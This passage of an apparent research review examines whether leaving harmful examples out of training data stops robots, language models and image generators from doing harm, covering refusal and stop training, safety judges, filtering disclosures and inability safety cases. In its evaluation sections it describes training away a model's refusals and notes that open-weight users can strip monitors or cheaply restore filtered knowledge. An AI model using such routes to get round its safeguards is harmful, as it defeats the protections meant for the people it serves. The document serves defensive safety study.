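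In contrast to these results, π0 failed almost completely on new pairings in LIBERO. The difference may be that Chen and colleagues matched each harmful scene closely to a safe one, so a motion learned for the safe task may work in the harmful one with little change. The visual shortcuts described earlier would then give no protection, because a policy could do harm just by repeating a motion it was shown.

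*HazardArena* excludes harmful demonstrations only from the fine-tuning data. The policies had already learned from other data, which the researchers did not filter. The researchers also did not train a comparison policy on harmful demonstrations, so the results do not show how much leaving them out helped. No published study appears to have removed a harmful behaviour from a robot's pretraining data and then tested whether it still emerged.

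### Teaching a robot to refuse or stop

For the refusal training, Chen and colleagues added one generated example for every safe demonstration. In each generated example, the robot receives a harmful instruction, approaches the objects and returns to a resting position. This training nearly eliminated harmful completions on the real robot without reducing average success on safe tasks. In simulation, π0's rate of harmful completions fell from 33% to 4%, and most of the remaining failures came from pairs that were hard to tell apart, such as handing a baby a safe or a dangerous object. The refusal examples apparently covered the same hazards as the test, so the results do not show whether the robot would refuse an instruction involving an unfamiliar hazard.

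Leaving a task out of later training does little to prevent it if the robot has already learned it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy further on permitted tasks only. They then let the original policy begin a prohibited task in simulation and handed control to the retrained policy partway through. The retrained policy finished the task 99.7% of the time in one group of tasks and every time in another.

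The researchers' own method, SAFI, keeps the demonstrations of the prohibited task but changes what the policy learns from them: to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is, so that a robot holding a bottle doesn't drop it. The policy trains on these examples together with ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a handover, it completed prohibited tasks only 1.3% of the time, with no recorded drops or other physical incidents. In the two groups where the researchers tested each part of the method, it succeeded at 97% and 93% of permitted tasks.

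A robot can leave a prohibited task unfinished and still be dangerous. Liu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains the policy away from the demonstrated movements. This cut completion to 12.2%, but the policy's commands reached the controller's limits in every trial, and physical incidents occurred in 16.3% of trials. Holding still isn't always safe either. A robot already pouring boiling water onto someone's hand, for example, should not freeze in that position. Liu and colleagues used SAFI only on tasks where a scripted hold had worked.

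Both refusal training and SAFI depend on examples that pair the harmful instruction with a better response. A developer who filtered out everything related to the harmful task would have nothing to build these examples from. In language models, too, adding examples of good conduct did more than removing examples of bad conduct.

### Unsafe ways of doing permitted tasks

Some harm comes from doing a permitted task badly, so there is no harmful task to exclude from the demonstrations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots for violations such as pressing with more than 200 newtons, moving a nearby object by more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object by more than 15°. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their attempts broke at least one rule. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one. Some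 of these violations would be trivial in a real home, and the scenes contained no people, so the figures measure careless handling more than danger.

Developers can train against such violations directly. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train π0.5 further, which raised its share of safe attempts on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, instead used reinforcement learning with an explicit limit on safety costs. Let J be the expected reward for completing tasks, C the expected total cost of safety violations and b the limit on that cost. Training looks for the policy with the highest J for which C ≤ b. It does this by making the following quantity as large as possible:

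J − λ(C − b)

The weight λ grows while C is above the limit, so violations are penalised more heavily until the policy reduces them. Across three kinds of simulated household task, total cost fell by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and average success rose slightly. The policy still broke rules when it had to find and fetch an object, with an average cost of about 8, down from 43.

A limit on expected cost also permits rare but serious accidents. If 99 attempts have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 50, the average is 0.5. Tayal and Nambi (2026) criticise such soft penalties in *ShieldVLA* because some violations remain. Their method trains a second network to recognise when the robot is close to an unsafe state. The policy learns to pursue its task when the robot is safe and to concentrate on recovering when it is not. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by an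 average of 57% compared with SafeVLA's method, but it does not guarantee safety either.

### Limits on force and space

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and restrict what the robot may do with the policy's output. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that such restrictions are necessary because, if the only safeguards are inside the model, nothing stops an unsafe action when the model makes a mistake.

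Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 30 cm from a person. If d is its current distance in centimetres, a controller can cap its speed towards the person, in centimetres per second, at

v ≤ d − 30

The hand may approach the person at up to 20 cm per second when it is 50 cm away, but at only 5 cm per second when it is 35 cm away. It slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the boundary, whatever the policy outputs. This works only if the robot measures the distance correctly and the person doesn't move towards it.

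*VLSA* (2025) adds a constraint layer of this general kind to existing VLAs without retraining them. The layer improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and also raised task success by 17.25%. But *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which proposes a similar final layer, acknowledges that writing the constraints takes expert knowledge and that covering every task by hand is demanding.

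Barez recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These would prevent many injuries even if the model failed completely, although a strict zone would also stop a robot from handing someone a cup. They would not protect the power strip, because a robot can pour water onto it gently and far from any person. *open questions in physical ai safety* calls avoiding collisions and excessive force "action safety", which existing methods handle well. It calls choosing the right action for the situation "decision safety", which is a newer problem.

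### Checking the plan and the action

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move, and a second model can check that plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such a robot may write a correct plan and then do something else, such as picking up cream cheese when the plan says soup. Their method, SEAL, has the policy propose up to ten sequences of movements and simulates the result of each. A vision-language model compares the results with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that matches. On new combinations of familiar tasks, SEAL improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods. All these tests were in simulation, and a real robot would need another way to predict the results of its movements.

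SEAL checks whether an action matches the plan, not whether the plan is harmless. If the plan is to pour water onto a power strip, SEAL will help the robot do it accurately. On its own, it makes recomposition more reliable, including recomposition that a developer wants to prevent. It could help with safety if another check rejected harmful plans first, because the robot would then be more likely to stick to the approved plans.

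Sermanet and colleagues tested how well models make such judgements. In their ASIMOV benchmark, built partly from hospital injury reports, models judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. With a written set of rules in the prompt, the best result was 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's labels. This measures how well a model judges instructions and does not show that a robot policy would act on those judgements.

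Chen and colleagues tested a judge of this kind alongside their robot policies. A separate vision-language model assessed the scene, instruction and intended action, and could make the robot hold still. On average across hazard types, it caught 77% of harmful cases and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical hazard but none of the cases where the robot was about to throw away something valuable.

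The judge's success with electrical hazards suggests that models of this type can often recognise what is dangerous. Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on movements leads a policy to act without using this ability, though the judge was a different model from the policies it supervised. False alarms could make the judge hard to use. If one instruction in a thousand were harmful, a judge with these average rates would stop about 130 harmless tasks for every harmful one.

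## How should a developer choose what to exclude, and check that it worked?

A developer who wants to prevent a harmful combination can remove only examples of that combination, but the model may rebuild it from its parts. The developer can instead remove one of the parts, but this also removes every harmless use of that part.

### Removing a combination or one of its parts

Suppose a household robot could learn 50 actions and apply each to 40 objects. That makes 2,000 pairs, such as pouring with a jug, and the developer wants to forbid 20 of them. Leaving out those 20 removes only 1% of the pairs from the training data. But if the robot succeeds on 70% of the pairs it has never seen, it can still do about 14 of the forbidden ones. If it succeeds on 95% of the pairs it was shown, it would have learned about 19 of the forbidden ones from demonstrations, so leaving them out prevented only about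 five.

Dropping a whole action loses all 40 of its pairs, but it blocks every forbidden pair that uses the action. In general, dropping a actions and b objects leaves

(50 − a)(40 − b)

pairs. The cost depends on how much the forbidden pairs overlap.

| The 20 forbidden pairs | Cheapest parts to drop | Harmless pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| One action with 20 objects | 1 action | 20 |
| Two actions, each with the same 10 objects | 2 actions | 60 |
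| 20 different actions, each with a different object | 15 actions and 5 objects | 755 |

In the last row, no two forbidden pairs share a part, so the developer has to drop a separate action or object for each one and loses 38% of the harmless pairs. Removing parts therefore makes most sense when the forbidden combinations share a few parts that have few other uses.

This calculation assumes that the model can't rebuild a dropped part. But some parts are combinations of smaller ones, so the model may still be able to put them together. A robot that has never seen pouring, for example, may still pour if it can lift and tilt a jug. The safest parts to drop are those the model can't work out from anything else, such as the results of particular experiments.

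The developer can estimate the 70% figure before deciding by leaving out some harmless pairs that resemble the forbidden ones, training the robot, and counting how many of the omitted pairs it can do. The developer should also try to help the robot succeed, because the robot policy π0's success rate on one set of new combinations rose from 2% to 81% without any new demonstrations. If the success rate stays low even with help, removing the combinations may be enough for that model. If it is high, the developer has to remove one part of the combination from the training data as well, or rely on another safeguard.

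### A policy based on recomposition

In April 2024, ten AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to Safety by Design principles for preventing child sexual abuse material. The child-protection organisation Thorn drew up the principles with the group All Tech Is Human and some of the companies. All ten promised to detect abuse material in their training data and remove it. They also promised to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the data for image, video and audio generators. The stated reason is that some models have "compositional generalization capabilities" that let them combine the two (Thorn, 2024).

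Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to "separate" depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training datasets. This amounts to removing one component from any dataset that contains the other. For a general image generator, leaving out adult sexual content probably reduces its usefulness to most users much less than leaving out every picture of a child.

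Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, reports that leading companies had filtered several training datasets. But it warns that removing abuse material "isn't enough", because recombination remains a real risk. It says more companies need measures against recombination. Some of the review's figures came from the companies, and Thorn did not verify them.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) supports the general concern with an experiment on lawful kinds of unsafe image, such as violence, nudity and weapons. The researchers trained versions of the same image generator on about 8 million pictures, varying only the share of unsafe ones. Each version then generated 10,000 pictures, mostly from prompts designed to elicit unsafe results, and a classifier judged whether they were unsafe. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the generated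 ones were too. Removing all the unsafe training pictures that the researchers' classifier had found still left a rate of 16.6%. Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered it only to 13.6%.

Friedrich and colleagues think the generator can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. This is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because the component that interprets the prompt had already learned from other data that the researchers did not filter.

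The effect of filtering also varied by subject. Nudity and sexual content became more common as the share of unsafe training pictures rose, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with that share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn what nudity looks like, while hatefulness depends more on a scene's context. Exclusion should therefore work better on things a model must have seen in order to produce them than on familiar things that become harmful when combined in a certain way.

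### What developers say they filter

Companies disclose little about how they filter the data for their own products. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, the company reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filtering tools only as the company's moderation system and "safety classifiers".

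Google is similarly brief about its open-weight Gemma models. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. In its account of pretraining, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which gives the safety aim as reducing "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances".

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and "not safe for work" content from the training data. It plans to add detection for individual harms, so it apparently did not target weapons knowledge this time.

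Documentation for the newest closed models is no more detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to "the composition of our pre-training data".

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on an official form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal files. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4, states that the process "may also involve" filtering harmful content.

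An outside assessment, AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), gave Google's summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, mainly because its answers were too general. Yet the part on data processing, where Google describes its filtering, scored 90% for transparency. The form requires only a general description of the measures, so a developer can complete it properly without revealing how well the filter works.

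None of these descriptions gives the share of documents the filter removed or the share of harmful documents it missed. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports both. A company has some reason to keep its list of filtered terms secret, since the list could help someone find the missing material, but this reason does not apply to error rates.

### Comparing the model with an unfiltered twin

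The best comparison for a filtered model is one trained in the same way on the same data, but without the filter. If the unfiltered model can do something that the filtered model can't, the filter is the likely cause. If neither can do it, the developer learns nothing about the filter from the test.

A twin is expensive for a large model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 an hour. A developer can train a smaller pair of models instead, but the results may not hold for the large model, because the effects of filtering varied with model size in both the protein and the medical experiments.

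OpenAI has published one loose comparison of this kind. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but the two models scored about the same.

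Halving the data made little difference, but this doesn't show that complete exclusion would fail. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect. Similarly, in the image experiment, reducing the share of unsafe training pictures from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe results by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas removing the last 1.2% lowered them by about 4 points. A developer may therefore gain little from a partial filter.

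Even with a true twin, a developer can't tell whether any remaining ability comes from leakage or recomposition without searching the filtered data for missed examples, as the linguists did with their grammatical patterns.

### Testing knowledge, combinations and hidden ability

Closed-book questions test what a model knows without documents or a search tool. They are easy to run, but multiple-choice versions let a model use shortcuts instead of the knowledge being tested, and a model that has to answer immediately may fail a question it could answer after a few sentences of reasoning.

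A model's refusal to answer can also be mistaken for ignorance. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. Developers should run closed-book tests on a version trained in this way, since users of an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing.

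Questions about published facts do not show whether a model can solve a new problem. To test this, OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and add mistakes for a model to find. The procedures were not available online, so a model could not recall the answers. Every model scored below 36.4%, the score needed to be in the top fifth of the experts tested. However, these questions only test troubleshooting in writing, and a model could still help someone in other ways.

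A developer also has to test the complete forbidden task, because a model's results on the separate parts can overstate or understate its ability to do the whole task, as they did in Qu's experiments. If testing the real task would be dangerous or illegal, the developer can test harmless combinations with the same structure, although the model may do better or worse on those than on the real task.

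The number of attempts limits what such a test can rule out. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails all n attempts at a forbidden behaviour, a developer can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 failures, that limit is 0.3%. But if the attempts were spread evenly over 20 forbidden pairs, each pair was tested only 50 times, and the model could still succeed at one of them about 6% of the time. Even a rate below 0.3% may matter if later reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour.

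Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but does not show. To test gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained the model on biology problems with access to a web browser, then compared it with o3, a stronger OpenAI model. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of their own biology tests and did worse on the rest.

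A failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor method. A successful one is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew. To tell which happened, the developer can fine-tune the model on some of the excluded facts and test it on others that do not follow from them. If its accuracy on those other facts improves, this suggests that the model already knew them, unless the training just made it better at guessing.

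Developers have to repeat these tests after every later stage of training. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, the rate of unsafe pictures from the model trained without them rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers think the fine-tuning made the generator more capable and realistic in general. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing biology knowledge. Harmless training can make a model better at combining what it knows, but it can't supply facts that are missing from both the old and new data.

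### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one kind, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the system could not cause a given harm even if it or its users tried. If the argument succeeds, the developer does not have to predict what the system will try to do or rely on a monitor to catch harmful behaviour.

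Removing every example of a behaviour from the training data does not prove that the model can't produce it, because models can recombine what they learned from the remaining data. The developer also needs evidence about the finished model.

The developer needs tests that can detect the ability, and can confirm that they do by checking that an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data passes them. The filtered model must then fail at the complete task even when testers try hard to make it succeed, by letting it reason in writing, giving it many attempts, training it further and providing any tools that users will have. The developer also needs a reason to expect the failure to last. A good reason would be that the task depends on several facts that can't be worked out from the permitted data. The model's poor record at combining skills would be a much weaker reason, since a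 new training method could change that.

The argument has to cover every way the ability could return. Suppose a developer puts the chance that leaked examples taught it at 1%, the chance that the model can recompose it at 20%, and the chance that someone can resupply it at 4%. The overall chance that the model gains the ability is then at most

1% + 20% + 4% = 25%

A perfect filter would lower this limit only to 24%, so the developer would do better to study recomposition, even though the filter is easier to improve.

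OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss comes close to an inability argument. The company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach this level. They based this conclusion on tests of the model, so it did not depend on the filter having worked.

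OpenAI also argued that other open models were already almost as capable in biology. Reflection AI made a similar comparison when it rated Beam's risks as "Limited". This kind of argument is about how much risk a release adds, so it can hold even if the model can cause harm.

Developers of the strongest models may no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It believes the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but holds this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards that block dangerous biology requests in the public version, Fable 5.1.

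### Combining exclusion with other safeguards

Developers generally treat exclusion as one safeguard among several. OpenAI says that most of its effective testing and safeguards for GPT-4o come after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. It still considers filtering a useful additional layer.

The image experiment shows how much two layers can achieve together. Filtering alone reduced unsafe pictures from 20.6% to 16.6%. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with a safety-trained one reduced them to 13.0%. If each measure removed the same proportion with or without the other, the two together would give

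20.6% × (16.6 / 20.6) × (13.0 / 20.6) ≈ 10.5%

The measured rate of unsafe pictures was 9.6%, so neither measure made the other redundant. At that rate, a developer would also need to screen prompts or finished pictures.

The choice of other safeguards depends on who controls the model. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, restrict search and withdraw access. Filtering then reduces how much the monitor has to catch. Once a company publishes the weights, users can remove the monitor and train away the refusals. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but someone could probably remove this behaviour much as OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss. Filtering is harder to undo, although suitable documents and less than $100 of computing may restore much of what it kept out of a small model.

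For tendencies such as deception, adding examples of good conduct has worked better than removing bad ones. Robot developers can make a stronger argument that their system is unable to cause a particular harm, because they can limit the hardware. A motor too weak to crush a hand stays too weak whatever the policy learns or recombines, though the robot could still pour water onto a power strip.
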